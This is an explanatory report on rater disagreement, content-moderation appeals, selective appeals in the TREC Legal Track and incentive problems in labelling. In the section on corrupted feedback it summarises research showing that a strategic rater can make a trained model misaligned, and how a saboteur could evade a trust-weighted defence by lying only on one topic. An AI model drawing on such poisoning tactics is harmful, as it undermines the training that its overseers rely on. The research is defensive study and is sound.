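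So far, the aim has been to settle disputes correctly. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that some disputes should not be settled this way. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term should mean.

Two of the harms they describe bear directly on rewriting rules. The first is that people stop deliberating once an answer is available. Qualitative research teams, for example, argue over passages that fit no category and sometimes set them aside as "miscellaneous", and these passages often lead them to better categories. If a model labels every passage, teams lose the occasion for that argument. The second is that an early interpretation becomes hard to change. If a dataset's "toxic" labels come from a model, later studies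 may treat them as the truth.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this to the work on statutory interpretation. They see judges' disagreement about what serves humanity's benefit, which occurs in 85% of conversations, as evidence that reasonable people hold different moral views, rather than as an inconsistency to remove. They would worry more if every judge agreed, because one contestable reading would then look like the only possible one.

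The argument is strongest for rules about values and weak for medical facts. It is also conceptual, and its examples of harm mostly illustrate what could go wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. He, Nadeem and colleagues accept that vague rules can reflect a sensible compromise, and say they don't want to remove all ambiguity.

Experts may also learn less when revision is faster. He, Zhou and colleagues raise this concern about their method, since the weekly meetings taught the two teachers about tutoring as well as improving the codebook. Labelling a few well-chosen disputes might teach experts much of what the meetings did, but the study could not test this because its experts had already finished learning.

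A common defence of vague rules is that they let people with different views agree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found little support for it. They measure a rule's ambiguity by asking a varied group of raters whether it permits or prohibits each of a set of concrete cases. For each case, they calculate

d = 4x(1 − x)

where x is the average judgment that the rule allows the case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is 0 when all the raters are sure of the same answer and 1 when their judgments are evenly balanced. The ambiguity score is the average over all cases.

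The researchers used models as the raters in most of their tests. They then compared ambiguity with support for proposals in four public discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous proposals did not reliably get wider support across opposing groups. The researchers also examined statements written by the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator described earlier. Participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements, and opposition hardly changed.

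These are correlations, and the simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people. On 20 university speech policies, their scores correlated at 0.48 with human raters' scores. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. When policies were built so that the clear-sounding ones caused the most disputes, the direct ratings put them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Wording that sounds precise can still divide the people who apply it, so rule writers should test a draft on specific cases.

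A project can settle some disputes and leave others open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to judges who decide only the case before them and leave the larger question for later. Similarly, when the two tutoring experts could not agree on an utterance, they set it aside and returned to it once the codebook gave clearer guidance.

Narrow rules settle fewer future cases. In one version of the question-and-answer method, GPT-5.6 Sol could revise only the 12 labels that the questions were about, and accuracy was 58.0%. Accuracy rose to 60.5% when the model could also revise the other labels that came up in the experts' answers.

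The right scope for a rule depends on what the raters disagree about. For example, a medical codebook could require every answer about stopping beta blockers to include a warning, but leave open how blunt a chatbot should be with adults about their own medicine.

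## Appeals against content moderation decisions

Social media companies label posts as allowed or forbidden, then remove the forbidden ones and sometimes suspend their authors. People affected by these labels may notice a mistake and ask for another review. An author can appeal against a removal, and someone who reported a post can appeal when the company leaves it up. Both can appeal even if no raters disagreed about the post.

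### A cartoon that Meta kept removing

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person. Sixteen months later, software run by Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the post because the cartoon matched one in Meta's bank of forbidden images. Meta had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake.

The user appealed to Meta without success, and then to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions. After the Board selected the case, Meta decided the cartoon broke no rule and restored it. By then, 215 people had appealed against removals of the same cartoon and 98% had won, yet Meta left it in the bank until the Board took up the case. In its 2022 ruling, the Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images when users often win appeals over them.

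A split-vote trigger could not have caught this mistake, because the software treated every copy of the cartoon alike. Appeals can expose shared errors because they bring in someone with different knowledge, such as an author who knows that a drawing is satire. In the earlier example with trap items, 533 of 10,000 labels were unanimous and wrong. If each of those labels affected somebody and one person in ten appealed, about 53 would reach a reviewer and the other 480 would stay wrong.

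Some moderation errors go unappealed because the people affected don't know about them. A user may not know that a platform has reduced the reach of their post, and the targets of an insult may never see it. An appeal also fails to correct an error if the second reviewer makes the same mistake as the first.

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures, as Dawn reports. Users can appeal to the Board only after exhausting Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases to it. The Board's ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out could break the law. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

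The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, 33% more than the year before, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. It aims to decide standard cases in about 90 days and expedited cases within 30, but only two of the 65 were expedited.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it added $30 million in 2024 to support the Board's work through 2027. Dividing that sum by the Board's 65 decisions in 2024 gives about $460,000 per decision. This is only a rough guide to the cost, because the money covers more than one year and also supports the Board's policy work. Even so, this kind of review is too expensive for ordinary moderation decisions.

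Of the year's 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board uses when Meta reverses itself after the Board asks about a post, so at least 48% concerned a mistake Meta had already admitted. The Board reported overturning Meta's original decision in around 90% of cases for 2023.

### What an overturn rate measures

People are more likely to appeal when they think a decision is wrong, and the Board then looks for appeals that raise difficult or important questions. Because both steps change the mix of cases, the 90% figure does not mean that Meta gets nine in ten moderation decisions wrong.

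Suppose two platforms each make a million decisions, and their appeal reviewers never make mistakes. On each platform, 1% of the people affected by a correct decision appeal anyway.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 30,000 (3%) | 60,000 (6%) |
| Share of wrong decisions appealed | 10% | 5% |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 9,700 | 9,400 |
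| Share of appeals that succeed | 24% | 24% |

Two platforms can have the same appeal success rate even if one makes twice as many mistakes, because fewer of its wronged users appeal. An outside board could also overturn 45 of 50 appeals from either platform if it picked cases that looked wrong. Measuring the real error rate requires a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed, similar to the audits of unanimous labels described earlier.

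### Rulings that changed the rules

An appeal can reveal problems with a rule even when the Oversight Board upholds Meta's decision. In 2023, a user appealed against Meta's decision to leave up a video edited to suggest that President Biden had touched his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video was edited without AI and showed an action rather than speech, so the Board agreed in February 2024 that it could stay up. But the Board called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling altered content more widely instead of removing it.

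Meta began labelling AI-created or altered content in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram, according to the Oversight Board. This case would appear in a count of overturned decisions only as a decision in Meta's favour.

The Board has also prompted Meta to change a rule without a user's appeal. Meta asked it for advice on "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Meta banned users from applying the word to people it had designated as dangerous, and this led to more removals than any other word. But the word has several meanings, and people also use it in news reports and mourning. The Board advised Meta to allow it unless a post contained signs of violence or praised a designated person or group, and Meta ended the blanket ban.

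The Board then searched Meta's public data for posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number of these posts was 19.5% higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. The new rule may well have contributed, but people also had more reason to use the word because the war in Lebanon escalated that autumn and the Syrian government fell in December. A comparison with a similar word that Meta had never restricted would have been more convincing.

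How much the Oversight Board has changed at Meta depends on what counts as a change. The Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025 and classes 74% of them as implemented, in progress or describing work that Meta says it already does. Published evidence showed full implementation of 60 recommendations, or 19%, and partial implementation of another 47. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

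### Extra review for important users

Some users get a second review without asking for one. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta delays removing selected posts until more staff have looked at them. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the extent of the programme in 2021, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board to examine it.

One part of Meta's cross-check program gave extra review to posts from a list of protected accounts, including those of politicians, celebrities and business partners. In 2021 Meta added another part, which could cover anyone's post and ranked posts by factors such as their likely audience and the chance that a removal would be a mistake. That ranking, unlike the list, resembles the triggers for expert review described earlier.

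In December 2022, the Oversight Board concluded that Meta's cross-check program seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which Meta had said was its aim. Decisions took more than five days on average, and harmful posts could stay visible in the meantime. Meta had also not tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so it could not show that the extra review worked.

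There is a reasonable case for checking a prominent user's post more carefully, because wrongly removing it affects more people. Under the rule given earlier, this greater harm justifies review at a lower chance of error. A harmful post also does more damage when millions of people see it, which supports reviewing prominent users' posts faster and gives no reason to leave the most dangerous ones visible while they wait.

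The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt 11 in full and 15 in part, declined five and said it was still assessing one. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, so someone who reports a post cannot tell whether its author is getting special treatment.

### A right to appeal in Europe

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, gives users a right to appeal. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the system, so a platform cannot leave complaints entirely to software.

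Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator without first complaining to the platform. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that the service is usually free or cheap for users, and that the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The decisions are not binding, but platforms have to engage with the process in good faith.

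The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. PPC Land reports that TikTok and Meta reversed 35% of 16 million challenged removals in the second half of 2024. These reversals helped millions of users, but for the reasons above they don't measure the platforms' accuracy.

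Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. The largest set of published figures comes from Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The centre started with a grant from the Meta-funded trust behind the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The table uses the centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

| Stage | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Received | More than 24,000 |
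| Eligible | About 12,400 |
| Decided | 10,285 |
| Reviewers saw the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 (12%) |
| Reviewers saw the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 (17%) |
| Default decision for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 (72%) |

Reviewers overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases where they saw the content. If default decisions counted as reversals, the rate would be 88%, but most of that would reflect missing paperwork. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises much lower figures from the Commission, in which outside bodies reviewed about 1,800 cases and overturned 52% of those resolved. The two counts probably cover different periods and types of decision, so they can't be compared directly.

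In the year to September 2026, disputes rose to 43,000 and the overturn rate to 74%, according to the Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that this rate is based on nearly 5,000 cases in which reviewers saw the content. More than 1,000 of these concerned suspected scams that platforms had left up, and the reviewers found that 86% of those broke the platform's rules. Without the scam cases, the overall rate would still be about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the increase.

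Who complains also affects the results. Of the roughly 2,100 cases in the earlier report where reviewers examined content that a platform had left up, more than 1,000 came from three campaign groups. These groups looked for hate speech in particular languages and communities, and won 68% of their cases. They found posts that platforms' moderation had missed, including attacks on Roma people in Slovak. Because the groups were looking for bad moderation, their cases are not a representative sample of moderation decisions.

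### Winning without a result

Some users get a quick enough result from an outside body. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the removal and recommended limiting the picture to adults. Meta restored it in March 2026.

Users with suspended accounts have fared much worse. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes to the centre, which received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile, or replied that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension. If the centre then decides in the user's favour by default, the platform has no reason to think the suspension was wrong and can ignore the decision.

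Appeals Centre Europe reports that it requested more than 850 items from Google between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two. YouTube, which Google owns, had argued in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two sides later agreed on how to share data, so privacy alone is a weak explanation for why Google still supplied so few items.

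Even a full review may not change how a platform treats the disputed content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five dispute bodies. At User Rights, a body in Berlin, the final treatment of content matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Some of the article's contributors work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in promoting the system, but the contrast between TikTok and Meta is too large to be explained by that interest.

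Dispute bodies can save time by letting the platform reconsider first. At User Rights, platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate ranged from around 2% at one platform to more than half at another. This kind of review takes the least work, since nobody outside the platform has to decide the case. The corrections also suggest that some internal systems had missed mistakes that staff recognised once they read the user's explanation.

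The Oversight Board has also begun to look at account suspensions. In June 2026 it said that Meta's process for banning accounts raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

### Do corrections reach the software?

An overturned decision is a corrected label, which a platform could use to train the classifier that made the mistake. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could also use outside rulings to adjust automated thresholds or retrain moderators. They present this as an opportunity and give no example of a platform doing it.

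Meta says in general terms that its detection software learns from human reviewers' decisions. But Meta, TikTok and YouTube do not publish how many successful appeals are used to train classifiers, how much weight those examples get, or whether they reduce later mistakes. The European Commission explains that the DSA requires platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation, but an overall error rate does not show whether appeals reduced it. OpenAI has at least described how it used disagreements between its experts and GPT-4 to clarify a written policy.

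In the Colombian cartoon case, reviewers corrected the decision about 210 times, but each correction applied only to one person's post, and the faulty entry stayed in the bank. Removing that entry would have spared later users from having to appeal.

Corrected labels are harder to use for training a classifier than for fixing a bank of images. If authors can appeal against removals but few people contest posts left up, nearly all the corrected labels will be "allowed". A classifier trained on them could become too permissive, especially with the kinds of post whose authors appeal most. The weighting described earlier can't correct this bias, because the platform doesn't know how likely each person was to notice the decision, understand the appeal form and think it worth the effort. The platform would therefore need to add randomly chosen decisions that nobody had appealed to the training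 data.

### Mass reporting and unfounded complaints

People can also misuse reports by coordinating to get a post or account removed, which is called mass reporting. A hundred such reports may contain no more information than one, because the people who send them have not judged the post or account independently.

Mass reporting can get a harmless post removed even if the platform ignores the number of reports. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly removing the post. If 50 reports lead to 50 independent reviews, the chance that at least one reviewer removes it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A platform can prevent this by grouping reports about the same post and reopening a settled case only when someone supplies new information.

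Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of reports and complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider the number and share of unfounded submissions, and the person's intentions if these can be identified. This protects a campaign group that files hundreds of well-founded complaints, but a platform that wrongly judges them unfounded could silence a useful critic.

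Most failed complaints are probably not abuse, so a platform that treated everyone who made one as an abuser would punish people who were only confused. According to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, Tumblr received 153 appeals from people who had reported content and approved only one. But 144 were "invalid", meaning that they did not concern a decision on an earlier report, so these people had apparently used the wrong form. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received in 2025, and about half of those rejections were because the case fell outside Article 21.

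The fees also create incentives. When Appeals Centre Europe opened in 2024, it announced a charge of €95 a case for platforms and a refundable €5 for users, and it is now free for users. Free access helps people with good complaints, but it also lets people send bad ones at almost no cost. Users can choose among certified bodies, so a body that often sided with them might attract more cases and more fees. The DSA tries to limit this by prohibiting bodies from tying their members' pay to the outcome of a case.

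### Who appeals

Users in the United States and Canada submitted 33% of the Oversight Board's appeals in 2024, and Europeans another 25%. Central and South Asia accounted for only 7%, although India has more Facebook users than any other country. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 3%. Users in those regions are plausibly less aware of the Board and less confident that it will help. Moderation is unlikely to be accurate enough there to explain the gap, particularly as platforms have had weaker tools for many of the regions' languages.

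Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but in the year to March 2026 people had to fill in its forms in one of seven languages. The centre also complains that platforms do not clearly tell users that outside appeal bodies exist. This may help explain why it received 5,194 eligible disputes about Facebook but only 488 about YouTube, which is also very widely used.

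Poor forms can also discourage appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to support their appeals. Platforms that break the Digital Services Act (DSA) risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). The Oversight Board had already persuaded Meta to let people add context when appealing against hate-speech removals. This context can help a reviewer recognise satire.

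Delay affects some users more than others. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026 and has since cut that by about two weeks. A photographer may still want a picture restored after two months, but a candidate whose post disappears a week before an election gains little from having it restored after the vote. Users in the candidate's position have less reason to appeal, so the mistakes that most need fast correction may be among the least likely to appear in appeal statistics.

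## How raters and interested parties can game review

Mass reporting is a crude way to misuse a review process. People with a stake in the labels can also game review without breaking its rules, for example by appealing only the mistakes that hurt them or by adjusting their votes to control what goes to review. The TREC Legal Track, a public contest in document search, provides a detailed record of selective appeals.

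### Appeals over Enron's email

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so lawyers may have to search huge collections of email. TREC is a series of public tests of search technology backed by the US standards agency NIST, and its Legal Track measured how well teams could do such searches. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a round in which eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 569,034 messages from the energy company Enron. Each of the seven search topics was based on a document request in an invented lawsuit.

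For each topic, a lawyer called the topic authority decided what counted as relevant. Teams could question this lawyer for up to 10 hours (14 on one topic) before submitting their results. Professional reviewers and volunteers, mostly law students, then labelled a sample of the messages. The teams saw these labels and could appeal against any they thought wrong, giving their reasons. The topic authority made the final decision on each appeal.

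The teams submitted 24 sets of results, which conflicted with the reviewers' labels about 21,000 times. They appealed against 3,795 of these labels, or 18%, and won 91% of the appeals. These totals count a label more than once if teams appealed against it for several sets.

Some appeals exposed serious mistakes. One reviewer had marked 64% of a batch of documents as relevant, compared with an average of 9% in the topic's other batches. The reviewer had apparently misunderstood the assignment and marked documents about football, which belonged to another topic. The organisers discarded the batch.

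### From last place to first

The organisers scored each team by F1, which combines recall (the share of relevant messages that the team found) and precision (the share of its submitted messages that were relevant). Hedin and colleagues publish the sample counts before and after the appeals, so readers can recalculate the pre-appeal scores. The table shows these scores for a topic on energy schedules and bids.

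| Team | Conflicts with reviewers | Appeals | Successful appeals | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearwell Systems | 1,794 | 174 | 146 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Equivio | 1,373 | 932 | 925 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Integreon | 2,296 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

After the appeals, Equivio moved from narrowly last to clearly first. Its appeals also hurt Clearwell. Reviewers had marked 417 sampled messages that only Clearwell submitted as relevant, and only 157 of them kept that label after the appeals. Most of these reversals must have come from Equivio, since Clearwell had no reason to challenge labels that matched its own and Integreon filed no appeals.

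The topic authority defined the right answer and agreed with Equivio 99% of the time, so Equivio was probably correcting real errors. But Equivio had no reason to report errors that favoured it. Its rivals could have reported those errors, but they appealed against very few labels. The true gap between the teams may therefore be smaller than the final scores suggest.

Across the contest, teams that appealed a larger share of their conflicts achieved more of their possible gain in F1 (correlation 0.86). Hedin and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect skill, because a team that understands the topic authority will both search well and choose good appeals. On five of the seven topics, the results with the highest appeal rate had also matched the reviewers' first labels best. Equivio's topic was one of the two exceptions.

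Filing too few appeals can also distort a ranking. On a topic about contacts with financial analysts, one team filed none and the other challenged only a small share of its conflicts. Hedin and colleagues conclude that the two teams can't be validly compared on this topic, because too many mistakes probably remain. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) also found that systematic labelling errors left average scores fairly stable but could have a large effect on how search systems ranked.

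### Errors that no team would report

Competing teams can check one another only where their interests differ. Most of the sampled messages were ones that no team had submitted. When a reviewer marked one of these as relevant, every team on that topic lost recall and had a reason to appeal. Nobody had a reason to object when a reviewer wrongly marked one as irrelevant, because every team benefited from the error.

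Reviewers first marked 309 of these messages as relevant, and, as one would expect, only 74 kept that label after the appeals. Many of the 309 labels were surely mistakes, but the teams had no incentive to challenge any of the roughly 14,350 "not relevant" labels in the same group.

A few errors among those labels could change the scores greatly, because each sampled message represents many others. On a topic about destroying documents, the company H5 appealed against 234 labels and won 200 of the appeals, which raised its F1 from 0.17 to 0.80. Hedin, one of the organisers, worked for H5 but took no part in its entry. Each sampled message that no team had submitted represented about 204 others. If reviewers had wrongly marked just 13 of those 2,640 messages as irrelevant, H5's true recall would have been about 41%, compared with its final score of 76%.

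Errors at that rate are plausible. When new reviewers rechecked documents that earlier reviewers had called irrelevant, they judged 10% of them relevant in 2007 and 18% in 2008. The rate would probably be lower among messages that no team had submitted, because search systems may have ranked many of the rechecked documents highly.

Teams could also see which appeals would help them most. The organisers of the TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task* (2008) planned to hide which part of the sample each document came from, so that teams could not work out how a reversal would affect their scores. But *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) reports that teams received each document's probability of selection and their own preliminary scores, and could use the probabilities to prioritise their appeals. Teams received the same information in 2009. On Equivio's topic,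 a message that no team had submitted counted for 445 others, while most of the rest counted for about 37.

### Pay and the first vote

Paid raters usually care about pay and effort but not about which label wins. Suppose a project pays a bonus when a rater's label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who knows about rebound effects sees the four-day plan for stopping blood-pressure tablets and expects 80% of colleagues to call it safe. Answering "safe" would then earn the bonus 80% of the time, and "harmful" only 20%. The bonus therefore encourages this rater to withhold the most useful vote and repeat the error of colleagues who don't know about rebound effects.

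Raters who must discuss every disagreement for no extra pay can also save time by choosing the label they expect others to choose. Schaekermann and colleagues anticipated this in their 2018 study of crowd workers. Workers with fewer than ten disputes to discuss received ordinary labelling tasks to fill the remaining slots, so agreeing with others did not shorten the session. The researchers did not use these extra labels in their experiment, but a commercial project could, which would make the safeguard fairly cheap.

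The study also hid final answers until the whole group had voted. This safeguard takes almost no effort, but two rounds of comments would often have revealed how the others meant to vote.

Paying for discussion creates the opposite temptation. The researchers offered each worker a 50-cent bonus whenever a whole group agreed on the correct answer, which was five times the pay for an original label. A worker could therefore pick an unpopular label on purpose, give in during the discussion and collect the bonus. The filler tasks would not discourage this, because the session took about as long either way.

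The offer also pressured honest dissenters to give in. Suppose a worker is 60% sure of being right but cannot persuade the other two. Holding out earns nothing, because the group is not unanimous, while giving in earns the bonus if the others are right, which the worker thinks is 40% likely.

The researchers eventually decided to pay every group that agreed on a label, which cannot have affected discussions that had already finished. But a project that paid this way every week would teach its workers that they earn money by agreeing on any label, but not by agreeing that an item is "irresolvable". One remedy is to pay the bonus only on items with known answers, without telling workers which items those are. The study did not compare groups with and without any of these safeguards or payments, so it does not show how much they changed workers' behaviour.

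### Exaggerating a preference

Raters of chatbot answers may also want to influence the chatbot. Suppose three people score an answer from 0 to 10 and the project trains on the average. Two of them give 4 and 5, and the third thinks the answer deserves 7. If the third rater honestly reports 7, the average is 5.3. Reporting 10 instead raises it to 6.3, closer to the 7 that rater wants.

Now suppose the project sends the answer to an adjudicator whenever the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 4 points, and the adjudicator's score is final. The third rater's best report then depends on what the adjudicator is likely to think.

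| Rule | Best report for a rater who believes 7 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 6.3 |
| Average, with an adjudicator known to favour 8 | 8 or more | 8 |
| Average, with an adjudicator known to favour 2 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Middle score | 7 | 5 |

If the adjudicator is sympathetic, the rater exaggerates to create a dispute. If the adjudicator is hostile, the rater has reason to avoid a dispute, so in this case the honest score of 7 is the best choice. But a rater who believed the answer deserved 9 would also report 7, and the adjudicator would never learn of the stronger opinion.

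Under majority rule, a lone dissenter loses every 2–1 vote. But if every split goes to an adjudicator, the same rater can take any decision away from the majority by disagreeing. Raters who know the adjudicator's opinions can choose to disagree only when the ruling is likely to help them.

Using the middle score removes the reason to exaggerate. In the example, any report of 5 or more gives the same result, and a report below 5 can only move the result further from 7. But using the middle score also discards sincere strong objections. If raters scoring harm give 1, 2 and 5, the middle score is 2, whether the 5 is a tactic or a warning from the only pharmacist in the group.

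An adjudicator who decides every split also becomes a target for persuasion. In the Legal Track, teams could spend hours with the topic authority, the lawyer who would later rule on their appeals. Teams that spent more time with the lawyer tended to score higher, but the correlation of 0.42 was not statistically significant. Teams could have scored higher because they learned the lawyer's view or because they helped shape it. The scores couldn't be used to tell which, because the lawyer's opinion was the standard for all of them.

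### Corrupted feedback in theory and simulation

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, cite a theoretical result that a single strategic rater can make a trained system arbitrarily misaligned, and proofs that no defence can be perfect. They also cite experiments in which standard methods of learning from preferences failed when 10% of the labels were corrupted. These results show what a dishonest rater could do, but they don't measure how often paid raters try.

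Hosseini and colleagues developed a defence and tested it with simulated raters on robot control tasks. They add a trust value α for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−α(score of A − score of B))

With α = 1, this is the usual formula. A rater with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 tends to choose the lower-scoring option. Training estimates the scores and the trust values (α) together. A rater who consistently picks the worse option gets a negative α, so the method reverses that rater's labels and learns from them. In the simulations, performance stayed close to the ideal even with such raters in the pool.

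The method works only when most raters are reliable. If every score and every trust value changes sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so no one can tell from the labels alone whether most raters are honest or lying.

The method also assumes that everyone should want the same thing. This is reasonable when a robot has to open a drawer, but Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that people can legitimately want different things from a chatbot. A rater with sincere minority values could look like a saboteur, and the method might train the model on the opposite of what that person said. A saboteur could escape detection by labelling honestly on most topics and lying only about one company's products.

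### Limits on appeals and adjudicators

In 2008, the Legal Track let teams appeal a label only if it contradicted something the topic authority had told them or was plainly inconsistent with another label. Teams had to give a specific reason and, where appropriate, quote the document. These rules discourage frivolous appeals but add paperwork, and they don't make appeals less selective.

The 2008 adjudicators also knew which team had filed each appeal. The TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* (2009) called for organisers to combine the appeals and remove the teams' names, to prevent even unintentional bias. This takes little work, though an adjudicator might still recognise an argument from an earlier call with the team. The organisers did not test whether anonymity changed any rulings.

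The topic authority read written arguments against each challenged label, but nobody was assigned to defend the label, which may have contributed to the challenges' 91% success rate. Organisers could test this by mixing in documents whose labels nobody had challenged and asking the authority to judge them all without seeing the labels or arguments. The authority would then have more documents to read and no explanations to help.

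A cap on the number of appeals could make matters worse, because a team allowed only 50 would choose the 50 that helped its score most. A cap would work better if the organisers hid the sampling probabilities, as the original 2008 plan intended.

Rotating adjudicators makes it harder for raters to predict who will decide a dispute, but it makes decisions less consistent. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) studied judges who hear refugee appeals in Canada. Even judges who approved the same share of claimants disagreed about the correct decision for 13% of claimants. If adjudicators of training labels were equally inconsistent, about 620 of the 4,800 split items in the earlier example with independent errors would get a label that depended on who was on duty. A project can measure this inconsistency by giving some items to two adjudicators, which doubles the cost of adjudicating those items.

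### Checks that raters cannot predict

Having raters give their first label without seeing anyone else's is the easiest defence against copying, and the mammogram study that compared blind and unblinded second readers suggests that it matters. Raters can still guess what their colleagues will say.

Random audits of unanimous items can catch raters who correctly guess each other's answers and agree on a wrong label. *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposes this kind of check for contests such as the Legal Track. Organisers would ask the authority to verify a sample of the labels and use the results to estimate the error rate, instead of relying only on appeals. The sample would include mistakes that benefit every team. Hedin and colleagues also wanted future rounds to depend less on teams choosing to appeal.

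An audit needs fewer checks if it concentrates on labels whose accuracy varies most. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) derives a rule for allocating human checks among groups of machine-labelled items. For yes-or-no errors, the number of checks in a group should be proportional to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. Suppose 10% of a project's labels concern medicine and 40% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. About 170 checks allocated by this rule estimate the overall error rate as precisely as 300 chosen at random. The project needs rough error rates in advance, and it should keep some checks in every group, or dishonest raters will learn which topics nobody inspects.

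An audit can also deter guessing if mistakes reduce a rater's pay, but the penalty has to be large. Suppose guessing saves a rater effort worth 5 cents a label and raises the chance of error from 20% to 50%. If experts audit 5% of labels, the penalty for an error must exceed $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.30), or $3.33. Honest raters, who still get 20% of labels wrong, would lose an average of 3.3 cents a label at that penalty, so a project would have to raise their basic pay to compensate.

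Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* recommends a similar check for scoring exams, in which answers that experts have already scored are mixed into each rater's ordinary work. Raters then have a reason to match the experts instead of one another. The method requires a reliable expert answer and enough expert-scored items that raters can't recognise them. It would be a poor way to pay people for their opinions, because they would learn to copy the experts' values.

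### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to reward honest labels when nobody knows the right answer. One version pays a rater for matching a colleague on the same item, then subtracts the same amount if the rater's label on a second item matches the colleague's label on a third. The subtraction removes the reward for agreement that would occur regardless of the items' content.

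Suppose 70% of answers are safe, and two raters independently label 90% of each kind correctly. If both report honestly, they match 82% of the time on the same item and 55% of the time on unrelated items. Their expected payment is the difference, or 27% of the full bonus. If both always answer "safe", they match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Under an ordinary agreement bonus, always answering "safe" would pay the most.

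But raters can still collude. Suppose half of the answers are long and the two raters agree to label the long ones "harmful" and no others. They match on the same item every time and on unrelated items half the time, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly twice the reward for honesty. Two tired raters who both judge answers by length would earn the same amount without planning it. The rule can therefore reward the shared errors that escalation already misses.

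Peer prediction also requires raters to label some of the same items, and it uses a payment formula that workers may find hard to trust. None of the labelling projects described above reports using it. A project that does should still include some items with hidden expert answers, because raters could agree with each other by judging length instead of harm, and only an outside standard can reveal this.
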